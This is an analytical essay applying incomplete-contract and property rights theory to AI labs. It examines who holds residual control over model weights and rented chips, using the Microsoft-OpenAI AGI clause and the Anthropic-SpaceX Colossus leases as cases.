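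Ownership could still matter in practice, where contracts plainly have gaps. AI labs would also find it hard to pay the fines. To deter the partner in the licence game, the fine has to exceed 8, twice what the partner would gain by lying. If the right to use a model were worth more than the companies that wanted it, none of them could credibly promise to pay a fine that large.

### When leaving is an empty threat

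Other critics accepted that ownership matters but disputed how. In the basic model, a better outside option always brings a better deal. David de Meza and Ben Lockwood, and separately Stephen Chiu, pointed out in 1998 that in many bargains an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. Suppose a lab and a cloud company can earn 100 together and would split it evenly. If the lab could earn 30 by leaving, it can't credibly threaten to leave, because staying is worth 50. Raising the 30 to 40 doesn't change the deal.

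This changes what the lab gains from investing. In the earlier example, one more unit of the lab's work was worth 10 inside the partnership and 6 outside it if the lab owned the weights, so the lab counted 8. Under the new rule there are three possibilities:

- If neither side would gain by leaving, they split the earnings equally and the lab counts 5.
- If the lab would do better by leaving, the company has to match what the lab could earn elsewhere, and the lab counts 6.
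- If the cloud company would do better by leaving, the lab has to match the company's alternative and keeps everything above that. It then counts the full 10.

Taking an asset away from the lab can make it work harder. If the company owned the weights and the chips and had a valuable enough alternative to working with the lab, the lab would pay the company a fixed amount and keep the whole gain from any extra effort. The basic model instead predicts that the lab would invest least in that situation.

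The original formula applies when the parties keep earning from their own assets while they negotiate, as a lab might if it could keep serving its customers. The 1998 rule applies when a party can take its alternative only by leaving for good, such as by committing the chips to another customer for years. Both situations seem likely in AI, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to predict whether ownership will encourage or discourage a lab's investment.

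### What people feel entitled to

Hart answered Maskin and Tirole by giving up the assumption of full rationality. In a 2008 paper, he and Moore proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. People accept terms they agreed to when they could still have gone to somebody else. But if the contract leaves a decision to one side, the other hopes for the best outcome the contract allows and resents getting less. It then keeps to the letter of the contract but performs grudgingly in ways no court can punish, which Hart and Moore call shading. A seller might deliver slightly poor quality, for example, or a buyer might withhold helpful information.

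Hart gives an example in which a buyer values a good at 20. The seller's cost will be 10 or 16, and both parties will see which, though neither can prove it. The seller has no money to pay for a contract in advance. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, so trade always takes place. But when the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10, and the seller, who hoped for 16, feels short-changed by 6. Under a rigid contract that fixes the price at 10, nobody feels cheated, but there is no trade when the cost is 16.

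Suppose each unit of resentment leads to shading that costs the buyer half a unit. The flexible contract then leaves him with 7 when the cost is low and 4 when it is high. The rigid one leaves him with 10 when the cost is low and nothing when it is high. If the chance of the high cost is 20 percent, he expects 6.4 from the flexible contract and 8 from the rigid one. He should choose the flexible contract only if that chance is greater than about 43 percent.

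This account survives the irrelevance theorem because even a clever game leaves someone with a choice that the other side can resent. It also gives ownership a different role, because talks can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone, and the parties then have to fall back on the assets they own. In the earlier theory, this never happened. The account may also explain why people leave gaps in contracts on purpose. In a 2013 paper that Klein discusses, Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that an explicit clause can make later renegotiation harder. In later work they found that a series of contracts makes renewal easy while conditions stay much the same, but can prevent a new deal when conditions change, because each side still judges fairness by the old terms. A lab and a cloud company that have dealt with each other for years might have this difficulty if chips suddenly became far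 more valuable.

Hart tested the idea with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in an experiment published in 2011, which his lecture describes with simplified numbers. Students acted as buyers and sellers, and each buyer met two sellers. The buyer chose a rigid or a flexible contract, and the sellers competed for it in an auction where the price rose from 10 until one of them accepted, usually close to 10. Chance then determined whether the seller's cost was low or high, and a high cost was fairly unlikely. Under a flexible contract the buyer then picked a price up to 16, and after trading, the seller could pay a little to hurt the buyer a lot.

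Buyers chose the rigid contract a significant part of the time and earned more from it than from the flexible one. If sellers were selfish and rational, they would never pay to shade, and every buyer should have chosen the flexible contract. But sellers often shaded under flexible contracts, even though buyers paid them more than the minimum, and rarely shaded under rigid contracts, which gave them almost nothing.

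In a follow-up experiment, buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price. This made flexible contracts work better, although rigid ones were still better at avoiding resentment. Jordi Brandts and colleagues, in a somewhat different setting, let people communicate freely after signing the contract and found that flexible contracts then did better than rigid ones. Talking may therefore remove much of the problem. The experiments involved students and modest sums. They support the idea that contracts set expectations, but they don't test the theory of ownership, because nobody in them owned an asset.

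David Frydlinger and Hart have since proposed that companies write guiding principles into their contracts. The parties agree, for instance, to be loyal, meaning that each gives the other's interests the same weight as its own, and to divide unexpected gains and costs equitably. The principles are meant to bring the parties' ideas of fairness closer together before a dispute arises, so that fewer people feel cheated, but they do not specify what to do about any particular event. This could suit a lab and a cloud company that know surprises are coming but cannot describe them. However, a court would find it hard to establish whether a company had been loyal, and a company that stood to gain enormously by breaking the principles might decide that the gain was worth the resentment.

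### Truckers, biotechnology and venture capital

Economists have collected much evidence that companies merge more often when their investments are specific to each other. Michael Whinston argued in 2003 that most of this evidence does not test the property rights theory. It fits the view of Williamson and of Klein, Crawford and Alchian, in which more dependence means more hold-up and a stronger case for merging. Under the property rights theory, the case for merging depends on whose investment is specific and how much ownership would change that party's incentive. A proper test would need data on the returns to each party's effort, which researchers seldom have.

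George Baker and Thomas Hubbard came closest to testing the theory with their studies of American trucking. A driver who owns his truck has good reason to drive it gently, because he pays for the wear. An employee lacks that reason, and before the late 1980s his company could hardly check how he drove. On-board computers then began to record speed and engine use. In government truck surveys from 1987 and 1992, Baker and Hubbard found that driver ownership declined where the computers came into use, particularly on long hauls. The theory predicts this, because ownership is less necessary as an incentive when a company can verify careful driving and pay for it. Theories about how employers balance several incentives predict much the same thing, so the result doesn't single out hold-up as the cause.

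The evidence from technology partnerships is more mixed. Josh Lerner and Robert Merges studied 200 biotechnology alliances, mostly between a small research firm and a larger company that paid for the work. The small firm kept more control rights when it had more money of its own. The basic theory leaves out limits on wealth, but a firm short of cash may have to give up control in exchange for funding, even if its own effort matters most.

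Daniel Elfenbein and Lerner examined more than 100 alliances that internet portals signed between 1995 and 1999. Asset ownership broadly followed the theory, tending to go to the partner whose effort was more important. Other control rights depended more on which partner had more bargaining power. The portals are perhaps the closest precedent for AI labs, because they were young companies signing deals in a fast-changing market. But the researchers had to infer the importance of each partner's effort from the nature of the alliance, and the contracts don't show whether the agreements worked.

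Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts allocated income, votes, board seats and liquidation rights separately. Control often depended on results. If earnings or net worth fell below a set level, the investor might gain control of the board, and if the company did very well, the investor gave up most of its control. Hart regards this as significant support for a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a founder cares about things besides profit, such as her vision for the company, and has no money to buy off an investor who would sacrifice them. The model is related to the property rights theory but leaves out relationship-specific investments. The study therefore supports the idea that people bargain over control separately from income, but it provides little evidence about hold-up.

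Researchers have also examined Hart and Moore's claim that non-human assets hold a firm together. Kaplan, Strömberg and Berk Sensoy found in 2009 that a start-up's line of business was a more durable source of value than its founders. Shai Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2017 that people matter a great deal to a start-up early on. Hart suggests that the balance may shift from people to other assets as a company grows and makes itself less dependent on any individual.

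Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that a private prison company has too strong an incentive to save money in ways that lower quality but don't break its contract with the government, such as hiring cheaper, less skilled guards. They cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent. Private and public prisons also differ in other ways, so this evidence supports the theory only weakly, but an AI lab whose contracts said little about safety testing would have a similar incentive to save money on it.

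### What carries over to AI labs

The venture capital contracts suggest that investors and labs can agree to shift control when a specified event occurs, without agreeing on every decision in advance. This works with earnings and net worth because accountants can check them. It would be much harder to make control depend on a model becoming able to do research. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents that operate a person's online accounts. The platform could refuse an agent that failed a verifiable standard for security and accountability, but could not refuse a compliant agent merely for being automated. In the paper's simulations, this does better than giving full control to either the platform or the user, but the simulations are presented as illustrations, not estimates of what would happen in a real dispute. The proposal also depends on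 someone being able to check the standard.

The trucking evidence also suggests that it might matter less who owned the chips if an independent party could verify how a lab used the ones it rented. The lab and the cloud company could then put more into their contract. Logs and audits might make this verification possible, as on-board computers did in trucking.

The prediction that assets end up with the owner whose investment matters most is riskier to apply to AI labs. Labs need far more money than most of them earn, so they may give up control for the same reason the biotechnology firms did. If a lab does not own its data centers, the reason may be only that it could not afford them. The field studies also cover ordinary business conditions, in which companies had time to learn from earlier deals, and none covers a period in which an asset's value multiplied within months.

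Unlike a truck, weights can also be copied and used by several parties at once for different purposes. The older tradition that Foss and Foss describe may fit this better, because it treats an asset as a bundle of uses that different people can control. Coase wrote in 1960 that a landowner has the right to carry out a limited list of actions, while other people may have the right to cross his land. Similarly, one company might control the sale of a model and another its use in research.

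## Who decides about model weights when a licence does not say?

A lab can divide the uses of its model among several partners only if the law lets it stop people from using the model without permission. The owner of a data center gets that power from ordinary property law, but the developer of a model has to piece it together from copyright, patents, trade secrets and contract law. Lawmakers wrote none of these rules with weights in mind.

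### What a developer can own

Copyright in the United States protects expression, not function. In *Baker v. Selden*, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system itself. Congress later wrote this rule into the Copyright Act. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a federal appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands because they were a method of operating the program. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, applies this reasoning to weights, which nobody can read as expression and which matter only because they make a system work. It concludes that weights are unowned under copyright law by design, so that useful knowledge stays open to competitors.

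Courts have not settled who owns model weights. The essay cites *Bartz v. Anthropic* in support, where a federal judge held that training on books transforms them into something functionally different. But the ruling addressed whether a lab may copy books for training, not who owns the resulting weights. A developer that relied on copyright alone would be taking a considerable risk.

Patents also suit model weights poorly. A patent protects a distinct invention that the inventor discloses, but training gradually adjusts billions of numbers, and the lab wants to keep the resulting weights secret.

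Trade secret law is more promising. It covers functional information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it so. Weights on a well-guarded server seem to fit, though the essay says only that they may or may not qualify. Even if they do, a rival may train a similar model independently, and a lab that publishes its weights loses the protection. The lab has a claim against people who steal or betray the secret, but this is a weaker right than ownership of a building, which holds against everyone.

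Contracts settle most of the remaining questions. In the standard agreements the essay describes, the vendor sells access to a service and does not hand over the model. The customer owns the outputs but may not train a competing system on them, and does not own what the model learns from the customer's use. The vendor usually also reserves every right the agreement does not expressly grant. This clause lets the vendor decide about any use the agreement does not mention, which is the power Grossman and Hart attributed to ownership.

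*Shadow Derivatives* argues that courts should hesitate before automatically enforcing such terms, because they use contracts to create an exclusive right that copyright law denies. A contract also binds only the people who signed it. Someone who received the weights from a thief would not have breached any contract with the lab, so the lab would have to rely on trade secret law. These terms are also standard forms for customers who never see the weights, whereas a partner that invests billions can negotiate for a copy.

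### A copy without the power to exclude

By 2020, Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3, a language model it had licensed from OpenAI. The press described the licence as exclusive, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, complained that this looked like the opposite of open. According to techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman replied that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products and that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself.

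Both companies could therefore use the same model at the same time, which the property rights theory does not allow for. Hart and Moore assume that if the parties fall out and split into two groups, only one group can control a given asset. That is sensible for a printing press, but a lab that gives a partner a copy of its weights still has its own.

With a copy of the weights and enough compute, the partner can run the model without asking anyone. But it cannot stop the lab from using the model or licensing it to the partner's competitors, unless the lab has promised not to. Hart and Moore define ownership as the power to exclude, so the partner is not an owner, even though it may have everything it needs for its own business. The copy also strengthens the partner's position in later bargaining, because the partner can carry on for a while without the lab.

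Hart's example of the rented machine also applies differently to model weights. A renter who alters a machine alters the owner's property, so the owner will want a say, whereas a licensee can alter its own copy of the weights and leave the original untouched. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost. Such work raises the question of who controls the improved version once the licence ends. Standard customer agreements usually give improvements to the vendor, but a partner with its own engineers has good reason to resist that.

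The end of a licence is also less final than the end of a lease, when the landlord gets the building back. The lab gets a legal right to make its former partner stop using the weights, but it may have to go to court to find out whether the partner has deleted them.

### Rights that would end at AGI

When Altman first described the lab to Musk in June 2015, he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide." This plan would have given those five people residual control rights over the technology.

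Four years later OpenAI needed far more money than donors had given it, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become the preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told the magazine that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. If the contract matched his description, OpenAI kept whatever it had not agreed to license to Microsoft.

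GeekWire, drawing on court documents, reports that besides its licence Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights and a say over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had supplied most of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto.

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI had built such a system. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, says the clause let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached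 AGI.

Two companies with billions at stake would be unlikely to agree on when a system had met that definition. They could argue about which work was economically valuable, whether "most" referred to jobs or to wages, and how much human help a highly autonomous system could have.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI, The Information reported in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

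The reported test was whether the systems could generate the profits, not whether OpenAI had earned them. Applying it would have required a forecast, which an accountant could not have checked against OpenAI's accounts, and the two companies would have had good reason to forecast differently.

If the definition of AGI depended on what investors were owed, the threshold may also have been rising each year for reasons unrelated to AI. California Insider reported from the trial on a Microsoft memo of January 2023, which put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion. From 2025 the target was to rise by 20 percent a year, before inflation, until OpenAI had paid it, so after four increases it would have been about $191 billion.

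### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but one of its executives testified that its rights over major decisions covered the conversion. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Microsoft broke no contract when it used its veto over the conversion to seek better terms on the AGI clause, much as the coal mine's owner could use the missing ash clause.

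Under the compromise that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." Those rights would be exclusive only until AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, which gave it a claim on profits however the licence ended.

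AGI would therefore no longer cut Microsoft off from the models. That settled the largest uncertainty in the 2019 clause, but some of the new terms created others. For example, the announcement does not specify who would decide which guardrails were appropriate if Microsoft wanted to run a very powerful model and OpenAI thought the safeguards inadequate. If the contract does not specify this either, Microsoft could run the model if it already had a copy; otherwise, OpenAI could delay handing one over.

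The agreement did address a situation like the dispute between the invented lab and its partner, who both wanted to use a model for AI research. In January 2025 Microsoft had said its rights covered use "within our products like Copilot," its AI assistant, which left it unclear whether they also covered research. The October terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

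These thresholds presumably cap how much compute Microsoft could use. In a takeoff, the cap might restrain Microsoft less than the parties intended, because if AI researchers found much more efficient ways to train models, Microsoft could build a far stronger model without using more compute.

There may also be a gap in the timing. The announced ceiling applies until OpenAI *declares* AGI, but Microsoft's rights to research methods last until the panel *verifies* it or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first. On this wording, Microsoft would be free of the ceiling while the panel decided, but would still have access to OpenAI's methods. The contract may well deal with this, but if it doesn't, OpenAI would have a reason to hesitate before declaring AGI.

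### A model that never leaves the lab

The October announcement treats research separately from models and products. It defines research intellectual property (IP) as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to research IP would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. "Beyond that", it states, research IP does not include model architecture, weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

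This distinction is difficult to apply to a model that OpenAI uses internally and never releases. Such a model is research IP, but it consists largely of architecture and weights, which are not research IP. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on the agreement, also found the distinction unclear.

On one reading, "Beyond that" means "apart from those models." An internal model, including its weights, would then be research IP, and the exclusion of weights would apply only to other models. Microsoft would lose its rights to the internal model once the panel verified AGI, or after 2030, but would keep its rights to released models through 2032.

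Under a second interpretation, weights are never research IP, whatever the model is for. The research IP in an internal model would be the confidential knowledge of how OpenAI made it. Microsoft could then claim the weights through 2032 even if OpenAI never sold access to the model.

The first reading seems more natural, because there would be little reason to give an internal model as an example of research IP if its weights and architecture were excluded. But the plain wording of the exclusions supports the second, and a lawyer could argue either in a dispute worth billions of dollars.

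The difference hardly matters until the panel verifies AGI or 2030 ends, because Microsoft has rights to both categories until then, but it matters a great deal afterwards. If the panel never verified AGI, the two readings would differ for two years, 2031 and 2032. If it verified AGI in the middle of 2027, they would differ for five and a half years, probably the years when an unreleased model would be worth most.

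The first reading would also give OpenAI a reason to keep its best model to itself. It could use that model for research, sell a smaller model that the research produced, and give Microsoft rights only to the smaller one. Hart and Moore's theory would predict this, since OpenAI decides what to release and therefore which category a model falls into. The word "intended" makes this strategy even easier. OpenAI might intend a model for internal use in March and release it in September, and the announcement doesn't specify whose intention counts or when.

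Even under the second reading, Microsoft might have a right to the weights but no copy of them, because a licence to use something doesn't necessarily oblige anyone to deliver it. If the contract required delivery only for products, Microsoft would have to sue for a copy of the internal model, and in a takeoff the model might be obsolete before a judge ruled. So in practice OpenAI probably decides what happens to a model it never releases, at least at first.

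### What survived April 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. They also said, in a line Willison quotes, that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later the companies amended the agreement.

Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft will stop sharing revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company.

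Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also took the words about technology progress to mean that the condition was gone. They are right about the revenue share, but the words they rely on apply only to those payments. The April announcement does not mention several of the October terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
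|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Rights to research IP, including internal models | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
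| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it doesn't change, so the rules on research IP, and the panel with them, may still apply. If they do, a declaration of AGI would still end some of Microsoft's rights. But the post describes the amendment as a simplification, so the companies may instead have removed these terms and not thought the removal worth announcing.

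Only the full contracts could settle who controls an unreleased model, and the companies published summaries instead. The notes on investments and other income in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, record $6.5 billion in net gains from OpenAI but do not describe the licence. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, cites the same report as showing that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion that year from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including cloud services and the revenue share. These figures show how much money depends on the relationship, but not who controls the model.

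OpenAI may disclose more about its contracts if it sells shares to the public, because a prospectus normally has to describe a company's most important ones. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* reports that OpenAI had filed a registration by June 2026.

### Control that depends on an event

Clauses that transfer rights from one party to another when a specified event occurs are fairly common. In Aghion and Bolton's 1992 model, such a clause can suit both a founder who has no money and cares about more than profit, and an investor who cares only about profit. They will later have to choose a course for the company in circumstances they cannot describe in a contract. But the contract can make the transfer depend on a signal that tends to accompany those circumstances and that a court can verify, such as a profit figure.

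This example uses invented numbers. The company can follow either the founder's plan or a purely commercial one, and good and bad times are equally likely. The investor receives all the profit. If the company follows the founder's plan, she gets personal satisfaction that she cannot sell.

| | Profit from founder's plan | Founder's satisfaction | Profit from commercial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 100 | 60 | 120 |
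| Bad times | 20 | 30 | 80 |

The founder's plan is better overall in good times, when it is worth 160 and the commercial plan is worth 120. In bad times the commercial plan is better, at 80 against 50. The investor has to put in 85 to start the company.

If the founder always has control, the investor makes 100 in good times. In bad times he would like to pay her to switch plans, but Aghion and Bolton assume she can make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She therefore demands the whole extra profit of 60, which leaves him with 20. He expects 60 on average, which is less than he has to put in, so he does not invest.

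If the investor always has control, he chooses the commercial plan every time and expects 100. The company gets funded, but in good times he destroys satisfaction worth 60 to gain another 20 in profit. The founder would pay him 20 not to, but she doesn't have the money.

If the founder keeps control in good times and the investor takes over in bad times, the investor expects 90, so he invests. The company also follows the better plan in both cases. A contract that makes control depend on events can therefore do better than one that gives it permanently to either side.

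The size of the improvement depends on how accurate the signal is. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, the investor sometimes gets control when he should not, or doesn't get it when he should. His expected return falls from 90 to 85, which is just enough to cover what he invested. If the signal is wrong more often than that, he won't invest.

### Why the parties moved toward dates

OpenAI in 2019 looked a lot like this founder. Its mission was something other than profit, and it had very little money while its investor had a great deal. The mission and the profits seemed most likely to conflict when OpenAI reached AGI. Giving the rights back to OpenAI at that point makes sense in the model, and it resembles the venture capital contracts in which investors give up most of their control if a company does very well.

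In the model, however, nobody can cause, hide or dispute the signal. Under the original clause, OpenAI's own board would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and OpenAI would have gained if the board decided that it had. Suppose that ending Microsoft's rights was worth $50 billion to OpenAI, and that a declaration that failed in court would cost it $1 billion. Declaring AGI would then be financially worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 2 percent. The board also had a mission to consider, so it might have held back, but Microsoft could hardly have been comfortable relying on that.

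The expert panel made a false declaration of AGI less attractive. It also made the event easier to verify, because a judge who could not tell whether a system was AGI could still tell whether the panel had voted that it was. But the panel only checks OpenAI's declarations. If OpenAI had reached AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid government attention, nothing in the announced terms would let the panel act on its own.

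The experts would also have had a difficult job, judging by what the two chief executives thought of AGI as a concept. The Decoder quotes Altman calling it "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissing self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking." In March 2025 OpenAI itself described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the panel would have had to pick a system only slightly different from the one before it, with billions of dollars depending on the choice.

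Property rights theory helps to explain another disadvantage of the old clause. Microsoft was supposed to help OpenAI build better models, but any work that brought AGI a year closer would also have shortened Microsoft's licence by a year. Microsoft therefore had less reason to do more than the contract required as the partnership became more successful. A licence that runs through 2032 regardless of when AGI arrives removes this problem. The cap on revenue sharing similarly improves OpenAI's incentives, because OpenAI keeps all additional revenue once it has paid the full amount.

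Dates are easy to verify, and neither company can bring them forward. But a date is a poor signal in Aghion and Bolton's terms, because the year 2032 has no particular connection with how capable the AI models are. Under their theory, both companies might have done better with a contract that named an event closely tied to AGI that nobody could manipulate, but the companies seem to have given up on finding one.

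Verification was probably only one reason for the change. The same amendment gave OpenAI the right to sell through every cloud company, which it badly wanted because it had agreed to a large partnership with Amazon in February. A licence and payments that no longer depended on AGI may have been among the terms OpenAI accepted in return. Analysts quoted by Foley suggested other motives, including regulators' worries about customers being locked in and Microsoft's wish to depend less on a single lab. The public terms don't show how much each motive mattered.

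The dates also shift risk between the companies. Microsoft no longer risks losing the models because of an early declaration, but OpenAI must keep licensing its models through 2032 even if they become far more powerful than anyone expected at signing. After that, unless they agree on an extension, Microsoft will have products built around models it no longer has the right to use, and OpenAI will be able to charge more for access because Microsoft depends on them.

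## Who decides about rented computing power?

A lab can no longer use rented chips once its lease ends, whereas Microsoft may still have copies of OpenAI's model weights after its licence to the models ends.

As with Hart's rented machine, the tenant gets the uses that the lease grants, and the owner decides everything else, including what happens to the asset after the lease ends. The wording matters as much as it does in a licence. If a lab has rented 10,000 chips to run any lawful software, it can switch them from serving customers to automated AI research without asking anyone, even if nobody thought of such research at signing, but if the lease covers only serving customers, the lab needs the owner's agreement. In both cases, the owner would normally decide when to shut machines down for repairs, whether to install newer chips and which tenant loses power first in a shortage, unless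 the contract covers these decisions.

The length of the lease matters too, because chips lose value quickly. If the value of using a chip falls by 40 percent a year, a five-year lease covers about 92 percent of the chip's lifetime value, so the owner's rights after the lease ends are worth little. A tenant that can count on only six months has secured about 23 percent.

A landlord can also take chips back under the contract. A termination clause lets one or both sides end the lease on notice, without giving a reason. Some contracts let the landlord reclaim the chips for cause, such as nonpayment or dangerous use. Both are specific rights in Grossman and Hart's sense. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus data centers concerns these two rights, not residual control.

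### The Colossus agreements

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the data center and also develops the competing Grok models. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, notes that Anthropic disclosed more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, but no price, length or exit terms. Verdict (2026) reports that the deal later expanded to a second site, Colossus II.

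Musk said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Cape Fear Advisors quotes each company's description of the agreements from its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies. Those descriptions include termination on notice but no right to reclaim chips for harm. SpaceX told the SEC that it did not have to file the contracts, so they may contain such a clause that the public cannot see, but Musk's remark alone doesn't establish that they do.

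In the papers for its share offering, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

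Eight days later Musk described the deal differently on X, as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In its final prospectus of June 12, SpaceX again said the agreements ran through May 2029, but added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the shortest time the lease could last. A 180-day lease would end unless both companies renewed it, whereas the agreements in the prospectus run through May 2029 unless one of them gives notice. The prospectus is the better guide where the two accounts differ, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

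In October Anthropic filed for its own share offering and reported much larger figures. After several amendments, it could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under terms running into 2029. The rent would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the agreements can end no earlier than early April and the end of May 2027, respectively. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 reported the same terms.

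The monthly rent had risen to about two and a half times the June figure. But when Anthropic published the new terms, the earliest end dates were only about five and seven months away, so neither company could count on the other for much longer than the six months the June terms had guaranteed.

In November the two companies gave different impressions of whether their deal would continue. According to Naslovi.net's *Musk* (2026), Anthropic executives had told analysts that it would not continue past the second quarter of 2027, the earliest Anthropic could be out of both agreements. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back. He later said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, roughly thirty times the power announced for Colossus 1. The filings don't commit the companies to ending the deal or expanding it. Anthropic can expect better terms if it seems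 ready to leave, and SpaceX if its chips seem to be in demand, so these statements are weak evidence of what either will do.

### What a right to reclaim would add

From early 2027, SpaceX can end the lease for any reason, so a right to reclaim the chips in response to harm would matter mainly because it could be faster. SpaceX might be able to use that right before it is allowed to give notice, or to take the chips back within hours instead of 90 days.

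Such a right works best when the cause is easy to verify. For example, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could terminate its agreement to rent chips from SpaceX if SpaceX failed to deliver access to Nvidia chips by September 30. Harm to humanity is much harder to prove. A judge might have to decide whether a model that helped a criminal write malicious software had harmed humanity, and whether one such case was enough.

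If the contract instead let SpaceX decide what counted as harm, SpaceX could invoke the clause when it wanted the chips for something else. It would then have nearly as much discretion as if it had never rented them out. SpaceX also controls the site, so it could switch the machines off first and defend itself in court afterwards. Anthropic might win damages, but it would have lost the use of the chips in the meantime.

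### Where the contracts may be silent

The clearest residual right over Colossus is SpaceX's right to decide what happens to the chips after Anthropic leaves. SpaceX could rent them to another lab, train Grok on them or leave them idle, and Anthropic would have no say.

Outsiders can only guess which decisions the contract leaves open during the lease. In May SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, where Anthropic was also renting capacity. The contract might guarantee Anthropic a certain level of service if power ran short there. If it didn't, SpaceX would decide whether to slow down Anthropic's work or its own.

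If a contract doesn't restrict how a landlord uses what it observes about a tenant, the landlord decides that too, within the limits of the law. A landlord can see how much power a tenant uses and when, which may reveal that the tenant is training a large model. Anthropic has warned investors that its other suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, may "gain insight" into its business and use it to compete, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

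The termination clause also affects matters the contract doesn't cover. Once the companies can give notice, Anthropic can threaten to leave over a decision it dislikes, and SpaceX can threaten to end the lease over how Anthropic uses the chips. Which company gets its way then depends largely on which would lose more if the lease ended.

### A landlord that is also a rival

SpaceX told the SEC in June that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, the computing capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was explaining why it had not filed the agreements, and a company must file a contract on which its business substantially depends.

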